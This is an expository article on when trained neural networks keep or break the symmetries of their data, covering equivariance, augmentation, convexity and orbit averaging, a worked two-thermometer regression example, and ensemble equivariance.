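# When trained models keep or break the symmetries of their data

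## What it means for a model to keep or break a symmetry

Many datasets have symmetries, which are ways of changing an input that leave the right answer alone or change it predictably. Rotating a molecule does not alter its energy, and a mirrored photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. A model trained on symmetric examples often does not become symmetric itself, even though it learns its behaviour from those examples. In the simplest case, every training photograph also appears mirrored with the same label, and the question is whether the trained classifier must treat an image and its mirror image alike.

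A trained model need not keep a symmetry of its data. In *Encoding Involutory Invariances in Neural Networks*, Bhattacharya, Mattheakis and Protopapas (2021) trained a small network to name the person in a photograph, using 165 pictures of 15 people. They then mirrored each picture and checked whether the predicted name changed. On pictures held back from training, it changed 48.9% of the time. When they mirrored pictures at random during training, the figure fell only to 31.1%. These percentages are consistent with 22 and 14 pictures out of 45, too few for the exact rates to mean much, but larger experiments show the same pattern.

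### Groups, orbits and the two ways to respect a symmetry

Mirroring a picture twice restores the original. Mirroring and "do nothing" together form a symmetry group with two elements. A symmetry group is a set of transformations where combining any two, or undoing any one, gives a transformation that is also in the set. The quarter turns of a square picture form a group of four, and the rotations of a molecule in space form an infinite group.

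If *x* is an image and *g* is a transformation in the group, then *gx* is the transformed image. The orbit of *x* is the set of all images *gx*, which here means the image and its mirror image. A few images, such as a plain capital A, are their own mirror images, so their orbits contain just one image. The isotropy group of a point is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged, and a larger isotropy group means a more symmetric point. The capital A's isotropy group is the whole group, while an ordinary photograph's contains only the transformation that does nothing.

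A model *f* is invariant if its output stays the same when the input is transformed, so that f(gx) = f(x). That is the right demand for a classifier, but not for every model. If a network draws an outline around the cat, then mirroring the photograph ought to mirror the outline as well. The general property is equivariance:

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x)

Here ρ(g) stands for whatever *g* does to the output. For the outline, ρ(g) is mirroring. Invariance is the special case where ρ(g) does nothing, as with the label "cat".

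Real models are usually not exactly equivariant, and the equivariance error measures how far off they are. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) defines it as the squared change in output, averaged over the group. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat and gives the mirrored photograph 0.7. Leaving the photograph unchanged contributes 0, mirroring it contributes (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and the average is 0.02. For a whole dataset, the error is also averaged over the images.

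Other researchers use other formulas, so an error figure means little unless its formula is given. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) divide the size of the change by the average size of the two outputs, which gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the same classifier. Bhattacharya and colleagues count changed decisions, which gives an error of zero, since 0.9 and 0.7 both mean "cat". If the outputs were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the squared error would still be 0.02, but the relative error would rise to 0.4 and the decision would change (with a cut-off at 0.5).

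### What training does

A neural network computes its output from the input and many adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes which small change to them would lower the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats. It may settle near a minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A minimum is spurious if gradient descent can stop there even though better solutions exist elsewhere.

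Modern networks are typically overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit the training examples, so very many different weight settings fit those examples equally well. This largely explains the results with faces. A network that correctly names every training picture and its mirror image must give both the same name. The training labels do not require this for a new picture and its mirror image, because neither was used in training. In the experiment with random mirroring, mirroring a picture changed the name the network gave for 14.2% of the training pictures and for about twice that share of the others.

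Adding transformed copies of the training examples, as in that experiment, is called data augmentation. The main alternative is an equivariant architecture, a network built to obey the symmetry exactly, whatever its weights. Mirroring needs only a small change to the first layer. Bhattacharya and colleagues made that layer apply each of its filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the picture) to both the image and its mirror image, then add the two responses. The sum is the same whichever of the two is the input, so the predicted name never changed when an image was mirrored. A model with no such constraint built in is called unconstrained and has to learn the symmetry from data.

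Bökman and Kahl compared the options on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 24 networks of each type and discarded the failed runs. One type was trained with an extra loss penalty that grew with the difference between the network's outputs for an image and its mirror image.

| Training | Accuracy | Relative mirror error |
|---|---|---|
| No mirrored copies | 87.9% | 0.410 |
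| Mirrored copies | 90.1% | 0.282 |
| Mirrored copies and a penalty | 89.2% | 0.063 |
| Mirror symmetry built in | 89.9% | 0.000001 |

Bökman and Kahl measured the error on training images, and augmentation removed less than a third of it. Error can remain even on these images because the formula compares the raw scores behind the decision, and two images can get the same label from quite different scores.

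The last three rows have nearly the same accuracy, so a symmetric model is not automatically a better classifier. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) found that augmented networks beat networks with built-in mirror invariance on small and medium training sets, though the invariant networks caught up as the data grew. Augmentation evidently helps in some way besides teaching the symmetry. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the limits of teaching a symmetry this way. An infinite group produces more copies than any training set can hold, and the network uses capacity to learn the same pattern in many positions. Inside an image network, *SEIS* (2026) measured an equivariance score of about 0.62 with augmentation (by shifts, rotations and the like) and about 0.45 without it.

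### Three places where a symmetry can hold

The phrase "the symmetry is broken" is ambiguous because three things can each be symmetric or not: the data, the collection of models that many training runs would produce, and the one model that somebody actually trained.

The data have a symmetry if transforming the inputs, and the labels where necessary, leaves the data distribution unchanged. For mirroring photographs, this means a picture with its label is as likely as the mirrored picture with the same label. This is nearly true of ordinary photographs, but it can fail when the data include text. The training data for *SIGMA* (2026), a system that marks the part of a picture that an edit has changed, include written instructions, 5.7% of which contain expressions such as "left" or "right". When a picture is mirrored but its instruction is kept, these words refer to the wrong side. Mirroring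 half the pictures at random therefore mismatched about 2.9% of the training samples.

Data symmetry also differs from an intended symmetry, which is an invariance the designers want whether or not the data have it. For example, an employer may want a screening model to ignore applicants' names even though names influenced past hiring decisions.

Bökman and Kahl argue that the collection of models, the least familiar of the three, should be symmetric when the data are. For any training run, they consider a second run that starts with every filter mirrored and sees the mirrored version of each training picture in the same order. Each step of the second run mirrors the same step of the first, so it ends with the same network, but with mirrored filters. The two runs are equally likely, because a filter and its mirror image are equally likely in the random starting weights, and a picture and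 its mirror image are equally likely in the data. If one run yields the classifier that outputs 0.9 for a picture and 0.7 for its mirror image, an equally likely run yields one that outputs 0.7 and 0.9. Averaged over all runs, both pictures get the same score.

None of this makes either classifier symmetric. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves that very wide networks trained with augmentation have an equivariant distribution, even though the individual networks generally are not equivariant. The argument also depends on the architecture, which *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) tests with deliberately asymmetric filters.

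Suppose the data have a symmetry and the network can represent the transformed copy of any model it can represent. A model and its transformed copy then have exactly the same expected loss. If only one model achieves the lowest loss, it must be its own transformed copy, which makes it invariant. If several models tie for the lowest loss, the transformed copy of one may be another, so a best model need not be invariant. Chlon and Chlon prove this for symmetry groups in general.

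Their example of a tie is the cosine of the angle between two directions in space, x and y. With the directions written as vectors of length one, the cosine is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, and rotating both directions together leaves it unchanged. A model allowed only two products instead of three can do no better than x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ or a rotated version of that, which ignores one axis. A rotation-invariant model with two products can only output a constant. Every best model here therefore breaks the symmetry, and neither more data nor longer training would help.

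### Explicit and spontaneous breaking

Symmetry breaking is explicit when the model's asymmetry comes from one in the data, the objective or the architecture. For example, most of the cats in the training data might face left. The cause can also be obscure. Bökman and Kahl mirrored every filter in a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. They traced the drop to layers that cross the picture in steps of two pixels, starting at the left edge. When the width is even, these layers never reach the right edge, so the architecture treats left and right differently.

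Symmetry breaking is spontaneous when the data, the objective and the training procedure are all symmetric but the single model that training produces is not. The term comes from physics, and the usual example is a ball on top of a perfectly round hill. The hill is the same in every direction, yet the ball rolls down one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* adds that the possible end states are transformed copies of one another, and that the full set keeps the symmetry that each one lacks.

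Arjevani (2024), in *Symmetry & Critical Points*, offers a hill that one can compute with, though it has four hollows around it instead of a round trough:

h(x, y) = x⁴ + x²y² + y⁴ − 2x² − 2y²

Here *x* and *y* represent two weights and *h* represents the loss. Swapping *x* and *y*, or changing the sign of either, leaves *h* unchanged, and combining these moves gives a group of eight symmetries. All eight leave the hilltop at (0, 0) in place, so its isotropy group is the whole group. The lowest points are at (±0.82, ±0.82). (Arjevani's text gives the coordinate as √(3/2), but setting the slopes to zero gives √(2/3).) Only "do nothing" and the swap leave (0.82, 0.82) in place, so its isotropy group has two elements, and its orbit consists of all four lowest points.

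Gradient descent that starts exactly on the hilltop never moves, because the slope there is zero. If it starts at a random point nearby and takes small steps, it ends up in one of the four hollows. If the random starts are equally likely in every direction, each hollow gets a quarter of the runs. Although each starting point is asymmetric, the rule that picks them is symmetric, which is what matters for a training procedure. A strictly convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, has at most one minimum. As Arjevani notes, that minimum, if it exists, is fixed by the entire group.

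The source of the symmetry determines whether it matters which hollow training ends up in. A data symmetry transforms inputs and labels. A weight symmetry changes the weights without changing the function the network computes, for instance by swapping two hidden neurons (internal units of the network) along with their connections. If the four hollows differ only by a weight symmetry, they all hold the same model and no user could tell them apart, though weight symmetries do shape the landscape that gradient descent crosses. If the hollows come from a data symmetry, they can hold models that give different answers.

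Both kinds can also occur in one network. In the first layer of a network trained with the penalty, Bökman and Kahl found that nearly every filter either was symmetric or had a mirrored twin. Mirroring the filters produces much the same set in a different order, and reordering neurons changes nothing. The network can thus be close to invariant even though many of its filters are not symmetric.

### Questions to ask of any case

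Chlon and Chlon propose a step-by-step test for whether a symmetry violation comes from limited capacity. The first steps are to establish how the symmetry acts and whether the data have it. A broader set of questions also covers other causes.

1. Which group is it, and what does it do to the inputs and the outputs?
2. Do the data have the symmetry, or do the designers only intend it? If the data lack it, explicit breaking is the first suspect.
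3. Is the best solution unique? If several tie, a perfectly trained model may still be asymmetric.
4. What did training produce, in a single model and across many runs?
5. How large was the violation, and by which formula?
6. What restores the symmetry, and at what cost? An equivariant architecture makes it exact, and *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) finds a sharp divide in molecular models between built-in and learned rotational symmetry. A finished model can be repaired by orbit averaging, which replaces it by the average of its transformed copies. The classifier with outputs 0.9 and 0.7 would then give 0.8 to both pictures, at the price of running twice. For an infinite group such as the rotations, *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) suggests averaging over a well-chosen grid of rotations, which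 reduces the error or eliminates it.

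## A linear model with two interchangeable features

A linear model estimates the temperature *y* of a room from the readings x₁ and x₂ of two side-by-side thermometers. Its estimate is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where only the weights w₁ and w₂ are learned in training. In the training data both thermometers are always exactly right, so x₁ = x₂ = y. The estimate is then (w₁ + w₂)y, and its error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)y. On a temperature scale where the average of y² is 1, the average squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

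Any two weights that add up to 1 give zero error. Training often adds a penalty on large weights, which can help to choose among them, and the full objective becomes

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λ(|w₁|^q + |w₂|^q)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, which is 0.1 throughout this section, and *q* determines the penalty's shape. The symmetry group has two elements, "do nothing" and "swap the thermometers". Swapping the readings leaves the data unchanged, and swapping the weights leaves L unchanged for any *q*, but the outcome of training depends heavily on *q*.

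### Three penalties

With q = 2, the penalty of ridge regression, the lowest point is where both slopes of L are zero:

2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) + 0.2w₁ = 0

2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) + 0.2w₂ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₁ = w₂, and each weight is then 1/2.1, or about 0.476. There is no other solution.

With q = 1, the lasso penalty, L depends only on the sum of the weights, *s*, as long as neither weight is negative. In that case L is (s − 1)² + 0.1s, which is lowest at s = 0.95. A negative weight would increase the penalty for the same sum. So every pair of non-negative weights that sums to 0.95 minimizes L, including (0.475, 0.475), (0.2, 0.75) and (0.95, 0).

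With q = 1/2, the penalty adds up the square roots of the weights, so it is smaller when one weight carries the whole total. Splitting a total of 1 equally gives √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41 units of penalty, while putting it all on one weight gives 1. The best single weight solves 2(w − 1) + 0.05/√w = 0, which gives about 0.975. There are two such optima, which are mirror images. Both slopes are zero at the symmetric point between them, (0.482, 0.482), but this point is a saddle because L curves upwards if both weights grow together (curvature 3.93) and slightly downwards if one grows at the other's expense (curvature −0.075).

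| Penalty | Weights | L | Estimate for readings (1, 1) | Estimates for (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 2, optimum | 0.476 and 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.476 and 0.476 |
| q = 1, optima | any non-negative split of 0.95 | 0.098 | 0.950 | any non-negative split of 0.95 |
| q = 1/2, optima | 0.975 and 0, or the reverse | 0.099 | 0.975 | 0.975 and 0, or the reverse |
| q = 1/2, saddle | 0.482 and 0.482 | 0.140 | 0.964 | 0.482 and 0.482 |

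The last column shows what a user would notice. Swapping the two readings changes the estimate by (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂), up to sign. This is zero whenever the thermometers agree, so no test on data like the training data can reveal the asymmetry. If one thermometer fails and reads 0, the model with weights 0.975 and 0 is almost unaffected if the failed thermometer has weight 0, and useless if it has weight 0.975. The swap therefore changes the function the model computes, unlike a harmless weight symmetry, though only at inputs the training data never contain.

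Gradient descent treats the gap between the weights, w₁ − w₂, differently in the three cases. The error term pushes both weights equally and so never changes the gap. With q = 2 and a step size of 0.1, the penalty shrinks the gap by 2% per step, and the starting point is eventually forgotten. With q = 1 the gap stays as it was, provided both weights remain positive. A start at (0.3, 0.1) ends at (0.575, 0.375), so the asymmetry of the trained model is simply that of its random start. With q = 1/2 the gap grows, doubling about every 93 steps near the saddle, until the smaller weight reaches zero. (The slope of the square root is infinite there, so a program with a fixed step size will jitter around zero unless it holds the weight in place.)

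### Minimisers come in whole orbits

As with the tied models described earlier, if *w* is a minimiser, then so is any transformed copy *gw*, because L(gw) = L(w). *Variational methods in the presence of symmetry* (Borwein and Zhu, 2013) calls this the symmetric extremal principle. The set of minimisers therefore consists of whole orbits. It is a single point for q = 2, a pair of points for q = 1/2, and a line segment that the swap reverses for q = 1.

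A unique minimiser must therefore be symmetric, whatever the shape of the objective (Moustrou, Riener and Verdure, 2023, *Symmetries in polynomial optimization*). In practice, the difficulty is knowing that the minimiser is unique. The usual way to establish this is to show that the objective is strictly convex, which it is for q = 2.

### Averaging gives a symmetric minimiser

A function is convex if its value at an average of points is never above the average of its values at those points. The lasso objective is convex but not strictly convex, because it is constant along the segment of optima. The midpoint of this segment is a symmetric minimiser, and the other points are asymmetric ones. More generally, any convex objective that stays the same when the two features are swapped has a symmetric minimiser, provided it has a minimiser at all.

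For a finite group the proof takes two steps. Start from any minimiser *w* and form the average of its orbit,

w̄ = (1/|G|) Σ gw

where the sum runs over all |G| transformations in the group. First, w̄ is symmetric, because applying another transformation to it only changes the order of the terms. Second, convexity gives

L(w̄) ≤ (1/|G|) Σ L(gw) = L(w)

Nothing lies below the minimum, so w̄ is a minimiser as well. For the lasso, averaging (0.95, 0) with (0, 0.95) gives (0.475, 0.475).

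The proof requires that a minimiser exists, that the transformations are linear so that *g* can be applied term by term, and that the average is itself a permitted solution. *On the existence of symmetric minimizers* (Stylianou, 2018) makes this last condition explicit by requiring the permitted set to be closed and convex. The theorem covers compact groups, such as the rotations of space, which have infinitely many members but still have a uniform distribution (the Haar measure). An integral over that distribution replaces the sum, and the objective must also satisfy a mild continuity condition.

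Some groups, such as the shifts of an endless sequence by any whole number of places, have no uniform distribution. *Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* (Orbanz, 2024) extends the argument to many of these groups by averaging over larger and larger parts of the group. For the shifts, these parts can be the sets of all shifts from −*n* to *n*. Shifting by a further *k* places turns such a set into the shifts from −*n* + *k* to *n* + *k*, which shares all but *k* of its 2*n* + 1 members with the original. As *n* grows, the extra shift makes less and less difference to the average, and if the averages converge, their limit is symmetric. A group that contains such a sequence of sets is called amenable.

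The averages do not always converge. For example, if the objective is constant over probability distributions on the whole numbers, every distribution is a minimiser. But a shift-invariant distribution would have to give every whole number the same probability, which is impossible. Averaging a distribution over more and more shifts only spreads it thinner. Orbanz rules this out by requiring the orbitope to be compact. The orbitope is the set of all weighted averages of a point's transformed copies, together with their limits. If the objective is also convex and satisfies the same sort of continuity condition, the orbitope always contains a symmetric point whose value is no higher than the original point's.

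The theorem shows that at least one minimiser is symmetric, but it is easily misread as saying that every minimiser is. Borwein and Zhu themselves write that the minimiser of a convex function that is unchanged by permuting its variables must have equal coordinates. The lasso objective meets all their conditions, yet (0.95, 0) is one of its minimisers. Their application is sound because its objective, the sum of −log xₙ over positive numbers with a fixed sum, is strictly convex. Minimising it makes all the numbers equal, which proves that the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean.

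In physics, too, a problem can have a symmetric solution without every solution being symmetric. An important example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each site of a grid points up or down and reversing every site leaves the energy unchanged. *A group-equivariant autoencoder for identifying spontaneously broken symmetries* (Agrawal, Del Maestro and colleagues, 2022) describes the equilibrium state as the solution of a convex problem, maximising entropy for a given average energy. For a finite grid the solution is unique and therefore symmetric. For an infinite grid below a critical temperature there are several solutions, and reversing every site can turn one into another. Their average is still symmetric. Standard simulations converge to that average, so the mean magnetisation is zero both above and below the critical temperature. Physicists therefore use the mean *absolute* magnetisation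 to detect the change. Averaging the weights of many lasso runs would hide their asymmetry in the same way.

### Without convexity

For q = 1/2 the averaging proof fails at its second step, because the average of the two optima has a higher L than either. Mathematicians have long known that a symmetric problem need not have a symmetric solution. In the mid-nineteenth century Terquem and Purkiss independently noticed that symmetric problems in several variables tend to have their maximum or minimum where the variables are equal. Bunyakovskij found a counterexample. Waterhouse (1983), in *Do symmetric problems have symmetric solutions?*, named the idea the Purkiss principle and proved a local version of it. If two smooth functions *f* and *g* do not change when their variables are permuted, and P is a point where all the variables are equal, then, except in degenerate cases, *f* has a local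 maximum or minimum at P among the points where *g* has the same value as at P.

The theorem does not determine whether the equal split is a minimum or a maximum of L. Let *g* be the sum w₁ + w₂, so that weight can only move between the two thermometers. The equal split is then a minimum for q = 2 and a maximum for q = 1/2. For q = 1, L is flat, so the equal split is neither in any useful sense.

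Arjevani notes that at a point where all variables of a symmetric function *f* are equal, the matrix of second derivatives has at most two distinct eigenvalues. One is the curvature when all variables move together, and the other is the curvature in every direction that keeps their sum fixed. An equal split therefore can't be stable against some shifts of weight between variables and unstable against others, however many variables there are. With ten interchangeable thermometers and q = 1/2, the equal split would be unstable in all nine independent directions that shift weight between thermometers.

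Solutions to non-convex problems can keep part of the problem's symmetry. Moustrou and colleagues report a theorem for polynomials that are unchanged by permuting their variables. If such a polynomial has degree four and attains a minimum, at least one minimiser has no more than two distinct values among its coordinates, however many variables the polynomial has. From degree six onwards, the limit is half the degree, rounded down. Arjevani stresses that for non-convex functions in general, a minimum may have no symmetry.

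### A symmetric start stays symmetric

Gradient descent can nonetheless end at the symmetric saddle. With q = 1/2 and a start at (0.1, 0.1), the slope of L is −1.442 in each weight, so a step of size 0.1 moves both weights to 0.244. The slopes are equal again at this point, so the weights stay equal at every step and approach (0.482, 0.482). The loss there is 0.140, compared with 0.099 at the minima on either side.

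The general reason appears in a proof by Palais (1979), in *The Principle of Symmetric Criticality*. Suppose the transformations preserve distances, as swaps, reflections and rotations do. The gradient of an invariant function then transforms in step with the point:

∇L(gw) = g∇L(w)

If w is symmetric, then gw = w, and the equation becomes ∇L(w) = g∇L(w). The gradient is therefore symmetric too, so each step of gradient descent from a symmetric point leads to another symmetric point, even if nearby asymmetric points have lower loss.

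Palais wanted to find critical points, where the gradient is zero. The gradient at a symmetric point lies along the set of symmetric points, so the point is critical if the slope along that set is zero. The saddle above, for example, can be found by setting w₁ = w₂ = w and solving one equation for w. Palais warns that this shortcut does not identify the *kind* of critical point. The function x² − y² is unchanged by reversing the sign of *y*, and the origin is a minimum along the symmetric line y = 0 but a saddle in the plane. The q = 1/2 objective likewise has a saddle that is a minimum along the line w₁ = w₂.

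Gradient descent can leave the symmetric points if the symmetry does not preserve distances. Palais gives the example of a shear, which slides each point (x, y) sideways to (x + ty, y) for some number *t*. The symmetric points are those on the *x*-axis, which the shear leaves in place. The shear also does not change the function f(x, y) = y. The function's gradient points straight up, so gradient descent starting on the axis moves off it at the first step.

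In the thermometer model, drawing training examples at random does not move gradient descent off the symmetric line either. The two readings agree in every example, so each example changes both weights by the same amount. As on the hilltop with four hollows, only an unequal start breaks the tie, and random initial weights are almost always unequal. Neural networks start with random weights for the same reason. Two hidden neurons that started with identical connections would receive identical updates and never learn different things.

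### From weights to predictors

The results so far concern weights, and in a neural network the loss is almost never convex in the weights. It is often convex in the network's *output*, as the squared error is, and that allows the averaging argument to be repeated one level up. For a predictor *f* that ought to be invariant, orbit averaging gives

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx)

Because the loss is convex, the loss of f̄ on each example is at most the average loss of *f* on the transformed inputs. If the data are symmetric, a transformed input with its label is as likely as the original, so each of those losses has the same expected value. The expected loss of f̄ is therefore never higher than that of *f*. This holds however *f* depends on its weights, so it applies to any trained network.

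In the thermometer model, averaging the predictor with weights (0.975, 0) over the swap gives the predictor with weights (0.487, 0.487). The two predictors make identical estimates on the training data. If each thermometer has an independent error with variance σ² in later use, these errors add 0.95σ² to the expected squared error of the one-sided model but only 0.475σ² to that of the averaged model. The averaged model is therefore strictly better in later use, although the penalty makes its L higher (0.140 against 0.099).

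Requiring the loss to be convex in the output excludes the count of wrong decisions, which averaging can increase. Suppose a photograph and its mirror image both show a cat, and a classifier assigns a probability of 0.6 to "cat" for the photograph and 0.1 for the mirror image. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the photograph is classified correctly. Averaging gives both images a probability of 0.35, so both are misclassified, even though the mean squared error falls from 0.485 to 0.4225.

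The data must be symmetric too, though less strictly than the proof suggests. Beck and Ochs (2026), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, consider data where the labels respect the symmetry but some versions of an input are much more common than others. For instance, most cat photographs are upright, but the correct label is the same when they are upside down. They prove that averaging still never raises the expected loss, provided that it weights each version by how often it occurs. Without this weighting, averaging can raise the loss. Suppose the correct output is 1 for every cat photograph, 99% of the photographs are upright, and a classifier outputs 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Its expected squared error is 0.01. A plain average outputs 0.5 for every photograph and raises the error to 0.25, while the weighted average outputs 0.99 and lowers it to 0.0001.

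Beck and Ochs also compared networks with and without built-in symmetry on eight tasks, several of which had unevenly distributed transformations. The symmetric network had a lower test error on every task, with reductions of 1.5% to 41.5% relative to the other network's error. These results fit the theorem but do not test it directly, because the two networks in each pair were trained separately and neither was an average of the other. The networks were also trained to minimise a mathematical bound on the error, and they performed poorly in absolute terms. The symmetric network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 72% of the test photographs. The guarantee does not hold if the labels lack the symmetry, and Beck and Ochs note that imposing the symmetry may then increase the error.

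### How the symmetry can still break

If the data are symmetric and the loss is convex in the output, some best predictor is symmetric, as long as the predictor averaged over the symmetry is permitted and incurs no extra penalty. A trained model can therefore be asymmetric only if one of these conditions fails, training misses the optimum, or several predictors tie for best. This gives five routes to asymmetry, which can occur together. The first four are compatible with spontaneous symmetry breaking, and the fifth is explicit breaking.

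1. The model class may not be closed under averaging. Suppose the model may read either thermometer but not both. The permitted weights then lie on the two axes, and the midpoint between a solution on one axis and its mirror image on the other is not permitted. Even with q = 2, the best model now puts 0.909 on one thermometer and nothing on the other. The two-product model of the cosine, described earlier, has the same problem, and so in general do neural networks of a fixed size, since the average of two networks with 100 hidden neurons each may need 200.

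2. Training may stop at a spurious minimum. The q = 1/2 objective has one at (0, 0), where L is 1. Raising one weight from 0 to a small amount ε adds 0.1√ε to the penalty and removes only about 2ε from the error, so L rises until ε is about 0.0006. This spurious minimum happens to be symmetric, but those of neural networks often are not.

3. The model may be free where there are no data. With q = 1, or with no penalty at all, the training data fix the sum of the weights and leave the split open. The split then depends on the random start, and it matters only for readings that disagree.

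4. The objective may be lower for a model that commits to one option, as it is for q = 1/2. Here more data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a better optimiser, which would only find one of the two asymmetric optima more reliably.

5. The data may not be symmetric after all, and a tiny difference can be enough. Suppose the second thermometer always reads 1% too low, so that x₂ = 0.99y. With q = 2 the optimal weights barely change, to 0.481 and 0.476. With q = 1 the tie is gone, and the only optimum is 0.95 on the first thermometer and nothing on the second. A very lopsided model is thus no proof of very lopsided data.

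## Ensembles of networks trained on rotated data

An ensemble is a group of networks that share an architecture and training data but start from different random weights. Its output is the average of the members' outputs. Practitioners use ensembles partly because disagreement among the members suggests that a prediction is uncertain.

Orbit averaging, described in the last section, feeds one model every transformed copy of an input. An ensemble instead feeds many models the same copy, so averaging alone doesn't guarantee that a picture and its rotated version get the same output. Gerken and Kessel nevertheless prove, in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, that the average is exactly equivariant if the networks are infinitely wide, the ensemble is infinitely large and the training data contain every rotated copy of every example. This holds at every moment of training and for any input,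 including inputs quite unlike the training data, even though the individual members are generally not equivariant.

The theorem covers any finite group. The main example here is the group of four quarter turns of a picture, which leave its label unchanged. The augmented data have this symmetry by construction.

### The neural tangent kernel

When a training step changes a network's output for one picture, x′, it also changes the output for other pictures, because the same weights produce them all. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how strongly the output at *x* moves when training pushes on the output at x′. To calculate it, take the slope of the output with respect to each weight, once at *x* and once at x′, multiply the two slopes, and add up the products over all weights:

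Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w)

In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, with suitably scaled weights, every random start gives the same kernel and training leaves it fixed. If the loss is the squared error, the output then follows a simple equation:

df(x)/dt = −η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The sum runs over the training pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ, *t* is the training time, and η is the learning rate. Each training picture moves the output at *x* in proportion to its own current error and its kernel value with *x*.

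This equation has an exact solution. Averaged over all random starts, the output at time *t* is

f̄(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt)) Y

Here X is the list of training pictures, Y is the list of their labels, and I is the identity matrix. The row Θ(x, X) holds the kernel values between *x* and the training pictures, and the matrix Θ holds those among the training pictures. The starting outputs do not appear because they average to zero.

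### Three steps to a symmetric average

The proof starts by showing that the kernel stays the same when both inputs are transformed, so that Θ(gx, gx′) = Θ(x, x′). In the first layer of a fully connected network, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, which rotations preserve. A fixed formula gives each later layer's kernel from the values in the layer before, so these kernels do not change either. (In a convolutional network, the kernel can also have entries for pixel positions, which move along with the picture.)

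The second step uses the fact that rotating every picture in the augmented training set only reorders the set. The kernel between gxᵢ and xⱼ equals the kernel between xᵢ and g⁻¹xⱼ, so reordering the rows of the table Θ by g gives the same result as reordering its columns by g⁻¹. The same is true of the inverse and the exponential of Θ in the solution above.

The last step is to put *gx* into the solution in place of *x*. The row Θ(gx, X) contains the same numbers as Θ(x, X) in a different order. By the second step, we can move this reordering past the middle of the formula and apply it to the labels instead. All four versions of a picture have the same label, so reordering the labels changes nothing, and f̄(gx) = f̄(x). If the labels should rotate with the pictures, the reordering rotates them, and the average is equivariant.

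As an example with mirroring, suppose the only training picture is *a*, with label 1, and its kernel value with itself is 2. A new picture *x* has kernel value 1.2 with *a* and 0.6 with the mirror image of *a*. For the mirror image of *x*, these two values are swapped. After full training on *a* alone, the average output is 1.2/2 = 0.6 for *x* but 0.6/2 = 0.3 for its mirror image. If we add the mirror image of *a* to the training data, also with label 1, and its kernel value with *a* is 1, the average output after full training is (1.2 + 0.6)/(2 + 1) = 0.6 for both. Earlier in training, both outputs are 0.6(1 − e^(−3ηt)), so they are equal throughout.

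A single member's output is this average plus a remainder that depends on its random starting weights. After training, the remainder is zero on the training pictures but usually not on others, and it generally differs between *x* and its mirror image. Training likewise preserved the gap between the starting weights in the lasso model of the thermometers.

### The argument without infinite width

Infinite width turns out to be unnecessary. In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, Nordenfors and Flinth generalise the argument about mirrored training runs from the first section. Let Φ be a network with weights A, and suppose its activation functions are equivariant, as they are when they act on each pixel separately. Rotating the input then has the same effect as rotating the weights backwards and rotating the output:

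Φ_A(gx) = g Φ_(g⁻¹A)(x)

In a convolutional network, rotating the weights means rotating every filter. On fully augmented data, the weights A and their rotated copy *g*A have the same loss, so the gradient rotates with the weights. A symmetric distribution of starting weights, such as the usual Gaussian, therefore stays symmetric throughout training, as with the mirrored runs. This makes the average of the models equivariant.

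The argument also works for stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses a small batch of randomly rotated pictures. A batch and its rotated version are equally likely, even though a single step is not symmetric. The theorem therefore holds for networks of any width and for any compact group, including the infinite group of rotations in space.

It does require that rotating a permitted set of weights gives another permitted set. Ordinary square filters meet this condition for quarter turns. Nordenfors and Flinth tested whether the condition matters by using 3×3 filters in which only some corner pixels could be non-zero. They trained ensembles of 1,000 small networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and tested them on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each photograph, they counted how many of its four orientations got the same prediction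 as the upright one.

With symmetric, cross-shaped filters, the average was 3.89 out of 4. With the asymmetric filters it was 3.66, or 3.82 if the symmetry-breaking corners started at zero. The gap was wider with 5×5 filters, where more of the filter could be asymmetric (3.90 against 3.76, with the symmetry-breaking pixels starting at zero). Here the architecture explicitly breaks the symmetry, though only mildly. The ensembles that started asymmetric also seemed to become more symmetric during training. The theorem does not explain this, because it only shows that a symmetric distribution stays symmetric.

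### Training algorithms with a symmetry

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, describe symmetry as a property of the training algorithm. Let 𝒜(D) be the random model that an algorithm produces from data D. The algorithm is equivariant if, for every transformation *g* in the group,

𝒜(D) has the same distribution as 𝒜(gD) ∘ g

In other words, training on rotated pictures and then rotating every test picture gives the same distribution of predictions as never rotating anything. This holds even if the data are not symmetric. When they are symmetric, gD = D, and the equation means that the distribution over training runs is symmetric too.

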